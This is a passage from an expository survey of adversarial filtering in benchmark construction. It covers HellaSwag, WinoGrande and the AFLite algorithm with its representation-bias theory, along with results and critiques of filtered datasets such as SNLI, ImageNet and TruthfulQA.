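Such a zone can exist because people and classifiers rely on different evidence. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) compared how well each could tell GPT-2's text from human writing. Human raters guessed after seeing 16 tokens, again after 32, and so on up to 192. Accuracy rose with length for both people and fine-tuned BERT classifiers. People noticed contradictions and changes of topic, while the classifiers picked up statistical oddities, such as too many common words.

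In that study, though, the classifiers were more accurate than people at every length, and even trained raters reached only 71.4% on the longest passages. In HellaSwag, people are far more accurate than BERT. This is probably because Ippolito and colleagues' raters judged passages with almost no context, whereas a HellaSwag question describes a situation that the ending has to fit, and because the filtering had already removed the endings that BERT detected most easily. The gap between people and BERT in HellaSwag is therefore partly a result of the filtering and does not hold for machine-written text in general.

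### What people had to correct

Without human review, adversarial filtering produced ActivityNet questions that were hard for people too. BERT scored 25.5% on them, about chance, and people scored only 60%. As in SWAG before its human check, many questions had no single right answer, because GPT's short endings were often reasonable things to happen next. BERT's fall to chance with GPT endings therefore partly reflects ambiguous questions, since some of its "errors" were endings that people also found acceptable.

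Zellers and colleagues repaired the questions in several rounds. As with SWAG, a worker judged the real ending alongside five generated ones. The researchers kept the real ending and the three generated ones that workers liked least, and replaced the other two with new endings. They used each worker's record to estimate how reliable that worker's choices were, and combined the estimates across workers. Finally, they kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers were most likely to pick the real ending.

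During the review, human accuracy on ActivityNet rose from 60% to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, reaching 51.7% on the finished ActivityNet test questions, about twice its score straight after filtering. Part of this increase comes from longer training, since the researchers fine-tuned BERT for ten passes over the finished data but only three during filtering. But bad questions had caused at least some of the apparent difficulty. The human scores are biased because the review discarded contexts whose real ending the workers disliked.

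### Results on the finished dataset

Zellers and colleagues measured human accuracy by giving 200 questions from each source to five workers and taking the majority vote. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. Half of the test questions come from *held-out categories*, kinds of activity or how-to article that are absent from the training set.

| Model | All questions | Familiar categories | Held-out categories | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
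|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| fastText | 31.6 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 33.3 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 33.3 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 36.6 | 31.5 |
| BERT-Base | 40.5 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT | 41.7 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| BERT-Large | 47.3 | 49.7 | 45.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| People | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 96.5 |

BERT-Large was still the best model, although the researchers had selected the distractors to fool it. Its accuracy was 4.7 points lower on held-out categories than on familiar ones, while people did equally well on both. This suggests that some of what BERT learned in fine-tuning was tied to particular activities. But most of the gap between BERT and people was present on familiar categories too, so unfamiliar categories were not the main difficulty.

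The wrong answers often share vocabulary with the context. One WikiHow passage advises pupils to blame technology for unfinished homework and mentions crashed computers and printers. The correct ending says that most people, including teachers, have had similar problems. BERT gave this ending a probability of 29.1%, and 61.5% to an incoherent one about flying at high speed on a plane with a failing laptop. In a question about sharpening knives, BERT gave all the probability to an ending in which the man uses the knife to smooth the stone.

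Zellers and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one dataset did well on the other. BERT-Large fine-tuned on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag's validation questions, 12 points below the same model fine-tuned on HellaSwag. On the WikiHow questions, which have no counterpart in SWAG, it scored 28%, barely better than guessing. In the other direction, the model fine-tuned on HellaSwag scored 15 points lower on SWAG than the one fine-tuned on SWAG, but it reached 69% on film descriptions, a source it had not trained on.

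They take this as evidence that a model hardly needed general common sense to solve SWAG. A model that had learned what usually happens next should have kept more of its advantage. However, HellaSwag's endings are longer than SWAG's and come from another source, and the researchers chose them to defeat BERT. The 34.6% result therefore shows that BERT's success on SWAG was narrow, but not how much of the loss came from missing common sense.

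### How long HellaSwag stayed hard

Zellers and colleagues plotted the accuracy of known models on HellaSwag against the computing time used to pretrain them. By extending the trend, they estimated that reaching human accuracy would take about a billion hours of pretraining on a fast graphics processor of the time, unless algorithms improved. BERT-Large had scored 63% on the questions filtered with BERT-Base, and from this they reasoned that a model stronger than the one used for filtering would do better but would not solve the task.

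The estimate did not hold for long. The HellaSwag leaderboard (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) lists BERT-Large at 47.3% on 19 May 2019 and RoBERTa, which Facebook AI had pretrained in much the same way, at 85.2% on 25 July. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports 93.9% for a model fine-tuned on several commonsense datasets. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023 with ten worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

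By September 2026 this level no longer required a leading model. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested two models on the validation set without examples in the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, scored 94.9%, and Jev, a commercial model that only chooses between fixed options, scored 95.5%. The corresponding human score is 95.7%. Developers still include HellaSwag in their reports on new models, as *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), a recent audit of its questions, points out.

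### Benchmarks that change with the models

Zellers and colleagues expected that someone would eventually solve HellaSwag, and they proposed responding with another dataset in the same format, built with the best generator and adversary then available. They argue that a fixed benchmark cannot reliably measure progress on common sense, because a model may solve it through cues peculiar to that dataset. Benchmarks should therefore *co-evolve* with models. In their view, the task itself would be solved only when nobody could build a new version that is easy for people and hard for models.

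This criterion depends heavily on the generator. With SWAG's LSTM, a new round would already have been impossible in 2019, because BERT could recognise its endings however long the filtering ran, but that didn't show that BERT had mastered common sense. At the other extreme, a generator may become so good that people accept nearly all its endings, which leaves almost no wrong answers to build questions from. Zellers and colleagues accept this link, writing that commonsense inference will remain unsolved "until generation is solved". But writing plausible endings and rejecting implausible ones are different abilities, and if one method can't produce new distractors, another might still produce hard questions.

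*DiscoSense* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) applied adversarial filtering with a stronger generator and a stronger adversary. Each question gives a sentence and a connective, such as "for example" or "however", and the right ending has to fit both. If the sentence complains that a friendly waitress kept forgetting things, the ending after "for example" should be something she forgot, and the ending after "however" should be something she remembered. Bhargava and Ng fine-tuned the language model CTRL to write endings for a given connective, and used RoBERTa-Large as the adversary. Over about 150 rounds, the adversary's accuracy fell from 86–90% to 34%. Three people then answered each question independently, and it was kept only if all three chose the right ending. People who had not taken part in this check scored 95.4%.

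Most BERT-type models scored between 32% and 37% on the resulting dataset, but ELECTRA-Large scored 65.9%. ELECTRA is pretrained to detect which words in a text another network has replaced, and Bhargava and Ng suspect that this helped it tell machine-written endings from human ones. Given only the endings, it still scored 43.3%. Although RoBERTa-Large was a much stronger adversary than SWAG's style models, it missed cues that a model with different pretraining could use. Bhargava and Ng conclude that filtering is only as good as its generator and adversary, and they urge researchers to look for other ways to make hard commonsense tests.

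It is also hard to update benchmarks quickly enough to keep up with models. Evaluations that their makers expected to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and each round of a dataset like HellaSwag needs thousands of human judgements.

Some benchmark makers have kept the principle without the filtering loop. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced older reasoning tasks with harder ones and used strong reference models to check the difficulty. A reference model solved one task, on long true-or-false expressions, by writing code, so the researchers replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which have to be judged from knowledge. They acknowledge that checking difficulty this way biases the benchmark towards the failures of the reference models. If the model had not used code, they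 might have left the task too easy for any model that did.

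## Removing whole examples from an existing dataset with AFLite

SWAG's filtering loop needs many candidate wrong answers for every question, which most datasets don't have. An NLI example has three fixed labels, so new wrong answers can't be swapped in, and a question with two handwritten options has only one wrong answer. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) removes whole examples and leaves the text of the rest unchanged. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras et al., 2019) introduced it to clean a new test of commonsense reasoning.

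Working without a generator also avoids SWAG's main weakness. BERT solved SWAG largely by recognising machine-written endings, and a dataset of purely human text can't contain that cue. AFLite also needs less compute. HellaSwag's filtering fine-tuned BERT-Large again in every round, whereas AFLite fine-tunes a large model once, stores its numerical representation of each example, and then trains only small linear classifiers on those representations. However, AFLite keeps only a fraction of the original dataset, while the SWAG loop ends with as many questions as it started with.

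### How WinoGrande lost three-quarters of its questions

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 pronoun puzzles that experts wrote to be easy for people but unsolvable by word statistics. For example, the reader has to say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large". The puzzles come in pairs, called twins, in which changing one word changes the answer. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had acquired common sense or were relying on statistical cues in the puzzles.

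They paid crowd workers 40 cents for each new pair of twins. Without prompts, workers tend to repeat the same puzzle, so each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Each sentence had to be between 15 and 30 words long, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then checked every question. A question passed if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the few words around the pronoun did not give the answer away.

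| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers wrote | 77,000 |
| Passed the human checks | 53,000 |
| Went into fine-tuning RoBERTa, then out of the dataset | 6,000 |
| Entered AFLite | 47,000 |
| Survived AFLite | 12,282 |

About one in four of the questions put through AFLite remained, or about one in six of those the workers wrote. Sakaguchi and colleagues split the remaining questions into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. They also released about 31,000 of the deleted questions as extra training data, so models can train on easy examples without being tested on them.

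Because the two sentences of a twin pair are nearly identical and have opposite answers, almost every word in them occurs equally often with each answer. Earlier researchers had tried to create this sort of balance by hand. AFLite scores each question separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other, which removes the balance for that pair. About a third of the surviving questions have no twin.

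To check the filtering, Sakaguchi and colleagues compressed RoBERTa's representation of each question to a single number and compared its distribution between questions whose answer is the first option and questions whose answer is the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 2.53 before filtering and 2.51 after random deletion. A filter that looked for single words associated with one answer reduced it to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12. The cues in WinoGrande therefore lay mostly in patterns larger than a word, such as a match in sentiment between the pronoun's clause and one of the options. But the check uses the same RoBERTa representation that AFLite had filtered on, so it confirms that the algorithm reached its target but doesn't show that another model would find no cues.

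RoBERTa, fine-tuned on all 40,938 training questions including the deleted ones, scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, where guessing gives 50%. The majority vote of three crowd workers scored 94.0%. A version of RoBERTa that received only the words around the pronoun scored 50.0%.

### Representation bias

Sakaguchi and colleagues described AFLite in about a page of the WinoGrande paper. A year later, Le Bras and colleagues, including three of the four WinoGrande authors, supplied the theory.

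Take a dataset D with inputs X and labels Y. A feature representation Φ turns each input into a list of numbers, as RoBERTa does when its last layer is read out. Let M be a family of simple models, usually linear classifiers, that predict the label from those numbers. The *representation bias* of Φ in a subset S of the data, written R(Φ, S, M), is the best accuracy that models in M can reach on held-out examples of S when they receive only Φ(*x*). A high value means that the features are enough to predict the labels. AFLite looks for the subset with the lowest value that still contains at least *n* examples:

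$$\underset{S \subset \mathcal{D},\ |S| \ge n}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M})$$

The lower limit *n* is there because a handful of well-chosen examples could be extremely hard to predict and useless as a dataset.

To turn the definition into something measurable, Le Bras and colleagues take the expected result of an experiment. Choose a random part T of S to hold out, train a classifier M_T on everything else in S, and record its accuracy on T. The representation bias is the average of this accuracy over all possible choices of T:

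$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} f_{M_T}\big(\Phi(x_i), y_i\big)\right]$$

Here *f* is 1 if the classifier labels example *i* correctly and 0 otherwise. SWAG's makers maximised a classifier's average loss on a left-out example, and this quantity is much the same but uses accuracy instead of loss. It also has the same flaw, because a subset full of labelling mistakes would count as nearly free of bias.

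Solving this problem exactly would take too much computation. Evaluating one subset S means averaging over exponentially many choices of T, and there are exponentially many subsets to compare. A dataset of only 100 examples has about 10²⁹ subsets of size 50, and SNLI has more than half a million examples.

The average over T becomes manageable because it splits into one term per example. If T always has the same size and every choice is equally likely, each example is held out equally often. The expected accuracy on T is then the average, over all examples, of how often a classifier gets each one right when that example was not in its training set:

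$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \tilde{p}(i), \qquad \tilde{p}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{T \ni i}\big[f_{M_T}(\Phi(x_i), y_i)\big]$$

Le Bras and colleagues call p̃(*i*) the *predictability score* of example *i*. Their formula includes the factor 1/|S| in the score, while their algorithm uses the plain fraction, as here. The sum has only one term per example, and a few dozen random choices of T are enough to estimate all the terms at once.

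Suppose five examples have scores of 1.00, 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, so the representation bias is their average, 0.70. Deleting the first example leaves an average of 0.625, but the four remaining scores came from classifiers that could still train on the deleted example. If that example shared a cue with the 0.90 example, the 0.90 score will drop when the classifiers train without it, and another example's score may rise. AFLite therefore has to recompute the scores after every round of deletions.

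Deleting the most predictable examples first is a greedy strategy that isn't guaranteed to find the best subset. Le Bras and colleagues also describe deleting one example at a time, or randomly sampling examples for deletion in proportion to their scores. They note that one could also estimate how each deletion would change the remaining scores before making it. They chose to delete a slice of the highest-scoring examples at once because it takes little compute, and left the comparison with the alternatives to later work.

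### The algorithm

The procedure needs one fine-tuned model at the start.

1. Fine-tune a large model on a small random sample of the dataset, the warm-up sample, and then discard the sample. For SNLI this was RoBERTa-large and 10% of the training data.
2. Run every remaining example through the model and store the output of its final layer before the label prediction. These stored numbers are Φ(*x*), and they stay frozen from here on.
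3. Split the remaining examples at random, *m* times. Each time, train a linear classifier on *t* of them and let it predict the labels of all the others.
4. For each example, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of predictions it received. This fraction is its predictability score.
5. Delete the *k* examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below the threshold τ.
6. Return to step 3. Stop when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold or when only *n* are left.

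The table gives the settings for the benchmark experiments, using the letters above for all of them.

| Setting | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits per round (*m*) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Training examples per classifier (*t*) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Deletions per round (*k*) | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Threshold (τ) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

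On SNLI, about 495,000 training pairs are left after the warm-up. Each of the 64 splits trains a classifier on 50,000 of them and holds out the other nine-tenths, so each pair receives about 58 predictions. Suppose 52 of 58 classifiers correctly label a contradiction whose hypothesis has someone sleeping. Its score is 52/58, or 0.90, which makes it a candidate for deletion, but AFLite deletes it in this round only if it is among the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs. Otherwise, the next round's classifiers score it again. A second pair that 40 of the 58 classifiers label correctly has a score of 0.69 and stays, because it needed 44 correct predictions to reach the threshold.

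With three labels, guessing would score about 0.33, so the surviving pair is still far more predictable than chance. The threshold removes examples that the classifiers reliably label correctly, but leaves many that they label correctly more than half the time.

The scores also become less precise as the dataset shrinks. When 92,000 pairs are left, each classifier trains on more than half of them, and a given pair receives only about 29 predictions. Reducing the dataset from 495,000 pairs to 92,000 at 10,000 a round takes about 40 rounds and about 2,600 linear classifiers. Training these takes far less computation than fine-tuning RoBERTa-large 40 times, as the HellaSwag procedure would have required.

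Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI to two sizes. The stricter version has 92,000 training pairs and serves as a benchmark. For experiments on what models learn from filtered data, they kept 182,000, because a model needs enough examples to learn the task.

### A test with planted cues

In a real dataset nobody knows exactly which examples contain cues, so Le Bras and colleagues first ran AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted the cues. Each example was a point on one of two concentric circles, labeled by which circle it was on. No straight line separates the circles, so a linear classifier can't solve this task, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel solves it easily because it can draw curved boundaries.

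They then added features to each point. For 75% of the points in each class, these features came from a distribution specific to that class, and for the rest they were random noise. A linear classifier could now predict the label from the added features alone. The experiment had four versions, with the circles progressively closer together. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over ten runs.

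| Separation of the circles | Linear, before | Linear, after AFLite | Curved, before | Curved, after AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 97.0 | 90.7 |
| 0.7 | 74.3 | 52.4 | 89.9 | 82.5 |
| 0.6 | 74.3 | 53.1 | 87.6 | 77.8 |
| 0.4 | 75.4 | 53.4 | 83.8 | 70.7 |

After AFLite filtering, the linear classifier performed close to chance, while the nonlinear one still solved most of the task. The nonlinear classifier also lost 6 to 13 points, with the largest drop where the circles were hardest to tell apart, probably because it had been using the planted features too.

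This is about as favourable a case as AFLite could have. The adversary was linear and the real task was not, so the adversary could predict labels only from planted cues. On SNLI, the linear classifiers use features from a RoBERTa model already trained on about 50,000 NLI examples. If that model has learned some genuine inference, its features contain the result, and a linear classifier can use it as easily as a cue. The circles show that AFLite removes cues when the adversary can use only cues, but not what it removes when the adversary has some of the skill being tested.

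In the version with the widest separation, Le Bras and colleagues also flipped the labels of some of the points with planted features, and AFLite deleted most of the mislabeled points. In real datasets, a wrong label more often makes an example hard to predict, which would make AFLite more likely to keep it.

### How far accuracy fell

For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the evaluation examples along with the training data, then trained and tested each model on what was left. As a control, they trained the same models on a random subsample of the same size and tested them on the ordinary development set. They filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, in the same way, using features from the image classifier EfficientNet-B7, and kept 40% of the images. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so it has two labels instead of SNLI's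 three.

| Dataset | Model | Full dataset | Random subsample | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| SNLI | BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| SNLI | ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 86.0 | 51.9 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| SNLI | People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 90.3 | not reported | 66.2 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 86.6 | not reported | 55.8 |
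| QNLI | RoBERTa | 93.7 | not reported | 77.7 |
| QNLI | BERT | 92.0 | not reported | 63.5 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 53.3 |

RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell 30 points after AFLite filtering. Training on a random sixth of the data lowered it by only 4.3 points, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. On ImageNet, the smaller training set explains more of the drop, about 6 of EfficientNet-B7's 21 points and 10 of ResNet-152's 27.

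Human accuracy fell about a third as much as RoBERTa's. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above people on the full SNLI data and 15 points below them after filtering. The human figure comes from the labels that SNLI's original annotators gave the development pairs. The majority of those same labels decides the correct answer, so the figure measures how often an annotator agreed with the majority. Disagreement rose from 12% to 22% of labels, so the surviving pairs are harder or less clear for people as well. Le Bras and colleagues call this a possible limitation, since a model-based filter may remove examples that are simply easy.

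The hypothesis-only model, which never receives a premise, relies on one known kind of cue. Filtering lowered its accuracy from 72.0% to 48.5%. If guessing still gives about 33%, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing but kept a substantial part. Some of the remaining advantage may come only from the filtered set's higher proportion of neutral pairs, since always answering "neutral" may now score above 33%.

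Filtering with a weaker adversary also made the benchmark harder, but by less. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the remaining examples when the features came from ESIM with GloVe, which predates BERT, and 71.4% when they came from BERT. By contrast, HellaSwag had reported that filtering with SWAG's small style models did little to make the dataset harder for BERT-Large. ESIM was probably a more effective filter because it is a full NLI model that compares both sentences, so the examples that are easy for it overlap more with those that are easy for RoBERTa.

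### What the repetition adds

Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a simpler filter, in which a single model picked the most predictable SNLI examples and these were deleted in one pass, leaving a set the same size as AFLite's. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on that set and 62.6% on AFLite's. The difference fits the theory that, once the strongest regularities are gone, classifiers trained on the remaining examples can find weaker ones. But the simpler filter used one model instead of 64 classifiers as well as one pass instead of many, so the 9.5-point difference can't be attributed to either change alone.

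Benchmark makers still delete whole items by difficulty, usually in a single pass and without training a classifier. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that read both images and text, started with 2,200 automatically generated questions and tried them on four large models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. It kept the 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly as the main pool for manual review. People checked this pool because no model solved 147 of the questions, and *ARCH-B* treats such questions as possibly ambiguous or invalid.

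*APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored so high that the benchmark barely distinguished between them. It then grouped the tasks into scenarios and kept the ten on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst.

These screens test whether a strong model can already answer an item. AFLite tests whether classifiers can learn to answer it from the other items in the same dataset, which is closer to the definition of a cue. *APEX-Accounting* does not claim to have removed cues, and its method is enough for its aim of spreading out the models' scores. The two approaches differ less than they appear to, however, because AFLite's classifiers start from the features of a model that has already learned the task.

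### What a lower score can and cannot show

The selection itself causes some of the fall in accuracy. Suppose that a dataset of 1,000 questions contains no cues that give away the answers, and a model answers 900 correctly because it has the skill. Deleting 700 of the questions it gets right leaves 300, of which it answers 200 correctly. Its accuracy drops from 90% to 67%, although the model is the same and the deleted questions were sound. A random subsample doesn't control for this, because it keeps roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions.

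After AFLite filtered SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 30 points and human agreement by 10. If AFLite had kept only the pairs with bad labels, human agreement should have collapsed too. The remaining pairs are therefore harder for models in a way that they are not for people, and the drop in accuracy is more than an arithmetic result of the filtering. The accuracy figures don't show whether the models had answered the deleted pairs through cues or through understanding.

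Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, isolated the effect of selecting test examples. They trained 18 models on the unfiltered training data of four datasets and applied AFLite only to the validation sets. Any fall in accuracy therefore came from the choice of test questions. AFLite's linear classifiers learned from training examples, and each round removed every validation example above the threshold, with no limit on the number. The researchers repeated the filtering with each of the 18 models as the adversary.

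The first round of filtering usually removed more than half of the validation set, and stronger adversaries tended to remove more. Stronger models may detect subtler cues, as ELMo did in SWAG, but they also understand more, and the filter deletes whatever its adversary can answer. On the two NLI datasets, filtering with a strong enough adversary reduced every model's accuracy to near chance. Most of the 18 models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model. Accuracy fell less on the two other datasets, which test multiple-choice commonsense reasoning. Phang and colleagues suspect that models had not yet mastered those, so the classifiers could not filter out the easy questions as readily.

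They also describe the limiting case, in which the linear classifiers are as capable as the models under test. Every model would then perform at chance on the examples that survived filtering, whether the dataset was full of cues or had none. A score near chance would reflect how closely the classifiers matched the models.

On average, filtering also lowers scores most for the models used to do it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the questions from it that eight models helped select for a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Five of the eight averaged 1.68 points worse on the kept questions, relative to their results on all of MMLU, than systems of similar ability that had no part in the selection. Individual results ranged from a 5.4-point loss for Llama-2-13b to a gain of about one point for Yi-6B, and the analysis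 is exploratory. An effect of this size would explain only a small part of a drop like RoBERTa's 30 points on SNLI, most of which BERT and ESIM shared.

WinoGrande offers more direct evidence that AFLite deletes useful material. RoBERTa reached its 79.1% after training on the whole set, including the questions AFLite had removed. When it was trained on only the 9,248 surviving training questions, it did no better than guessing, but 10,234 questions drawn at random from the full training set brought it to 74.7% on the same test. The deleted questions therefore taught RoBERTa something that carried over to the hard ones, because training on them should not have helped if they contained only cues that the filtering had removed from the test set.

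A filtered dataset can also keep cues that a much simpler method would find. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, mainly the number of negations, but also hedging words and length. Without the question, it identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. They then cut the benchmark to 476 questions in several ways and measured how well the six features still separated true from false answers. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance.

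| How the 476 questions were chosen | AUC of the six surface features |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.715 |
| AFLite | 0.603 |
| Filter aimed at the six features | 0.528 |

AFLite removed about half of the excess over guessing. The targeted filter was bound to do better, because it deleted questions using the same six features that the comparison measured. It also works only for cues that someone has already thought of, which is the limitation AFLite was meant to overcome. But counting words like "not" was enough to detect the half that AFLite left. Namjoo and colleagues explain that AFLite removes whichever pairs its classifiers find easiest, "for whatever reason", and on a question about a misconception, one such reason is that the embedding reflects which answer is true.

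## What models gain and lose when trained on filtered data

To test whether AFLite also produces better training data, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on three versions of SNLI: all 550,000 training pairs, the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and a random subsample of 182,000. They then scored each model, without further training, on several out-of-distribution tests. Such scores can vary a lot between training runs with different random seeds, so they trained each model five times.

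### The gain on HANS

HANS, a test by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, targets the word-overlap rule ("lexical overlap" in the table below) and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence rule is that a hypothesis follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This rule fails for the premise "The banker behind the lawyer coughed" and the hypothesis "The lawyer coughed". The constituent rule is that a hypothesis follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This rule fails for "If the singer left, the pianist stayed" and "The singer left".

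Le Bras and colleagues used only the pairs on which these rules give the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Rule that fails | All of SNLI | Random third | AFLite third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| Constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |

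Models trained on the filtered third scored 25 to 38 points higher than models trained on the random third, and they also outscored models trained on the full dataset. This is the best evidence that AFLite can improve training data. Still, the filtered model scored below 50% on the subsequence and constituent rules, which is worse than guessing between "entailment" and "not entailment", so it followed those rules more often than not. Its score on the constituent rule had a standard deviation of 15 points, so some of its runs were probably little better than an average run on the full data.

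The correct answer to every one of these test pairs is "not entailment", so a model can also raise its score just by answering "entailment" less often. Filtering left SNLI with many more neutral pairs than contradictions, which may have made the model answer "neutral" more often, and HANS counts that answer as correct. Scores on the other half of HANS, where the correct answer is "entailment", would show how much of the gain came from better reading and how much from a shift away from that label.

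### Smaller differences on other language tests

Le Bras and colleagues tested the same models on NLI Diagnostics, a handwritten set that sorts its examples by the kind of reasoning they need, and on stress tests. The stress tests check whether a model can handle difficult meanings (competence), irrelevant additions (distraction) and typing errors (noise).

| Test | All of SNLI | AFLite third |
|---|---|---|
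| Diagnostics: world knowledge and common sense | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8 ± 1.7 | 58.7 ± 1.2 |
| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 69.9 ± 0.9 |
| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7 ± 1.9 | 66.5 ± 1.7 |
| Stress: competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
| Stress: distraction | 73.5 ± 2.9 | 72.0 ± 1.8 |
| Stress: noise | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

Most of these differences are about as small as the variation between runs. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the model trained on filtered data matches or exceeds the one trained on the full dataset, within the standard deviation. The exception is questions about who did what to whom, where the model trained on the full dataset scored 2.7 points higher. This loss is surprising because many of the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS also depend on who did what to whom. It is consistent with the suspicion that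 part of the gain on HANS comes from a change in labelling habits.

The model trained on a random third of SNLI scored 68.4% on the competence test, about ten points below the other two models, and 78.6% on the noise test, about level with them. On world knowledge and common sense, however, it scored 56.4%, higher than both the model trained on all of SNLI and the one trained on the third that AFLite kept. The filtered model's lead over the full-data model on these questions therefore can't be credited to AFLite's choice of examples.

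The last language test was Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote hypotheses with a model in the loop, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. This time Le Bras and colleagues fine-tuned each model further on the training data of each round. Models that started from the filtered third of SNLI were more accurate than models that started from all of it, scoring 65.1% instead of 58.5% in the first round, 49.1% instead of 48.3% in the second and 52.8% instead of 50.1% in the third. They ran this experiment once, without a random third for comparison, so the improvement might come from training on less of SNLI rather than from the filtering.

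### The loss on ImageNet-A

Le Bras and colleagues trained two sizes of EfficientNet on all of ImageNet, on the 40% that AFLite kept, and on a random 40%. They then tested each model on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photos that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The models trained on the full dataset were easily the most accurate.

| Model | All of ImageNet | Random 40% | AFLite 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
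| EfficientNet-B5 | 16.5 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 20.6 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

EfficientNet-B7 scored two points higher when trained on the filtered data than on the random subsample, but ten points lower than when trained on the full set, because it had fewer images. The paper's introduction says that training on filtered data gives substantially better out-of-distribution results than training on the original data, in both vision and language, though the ImageNet-A scores contradict this for vision.

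### Choice of examples against number of examples

Filtering can be treated as two steps, first cutting the dataset at random to its final size and then replacing the random examples with the ones AFLite selects. For lexical overlap in HANS, the first step lowered RoBERTa's score by 31.8 points and the second raised it by 37.5, a net gain of 5.7. For EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet-A, the first step lowered the score by 12.1 points and the second raised it by 1.9, a net loss of 10.2. Filtered data can therefore be better than a random subsample and still worse than the full dataset. Comparing it with the random subsample shows how well AFLite selects examples, but someone who already has all the data needs to know the net effect.

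Le Bras and colleagues think pretraining explains much of the contrast. RoBERTa had learned from a very large amount of text before it was trained on SNLI, so an easy pair about dogs and animals probably taught it little. The EfficientNets started with random weights and had to learn what every kind of object looks like from the remaining photos. ImageNet also has many classes of unequal size, which makes it harder to find a small subset that covers them all.

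Research on *data pruning*, the deletion of training examples to save computation without losing accuracy, supports this explanation. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues took an image model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The model did at least as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. Earlier researchers who trained networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch could drop only about half of the data without losing accuracy.

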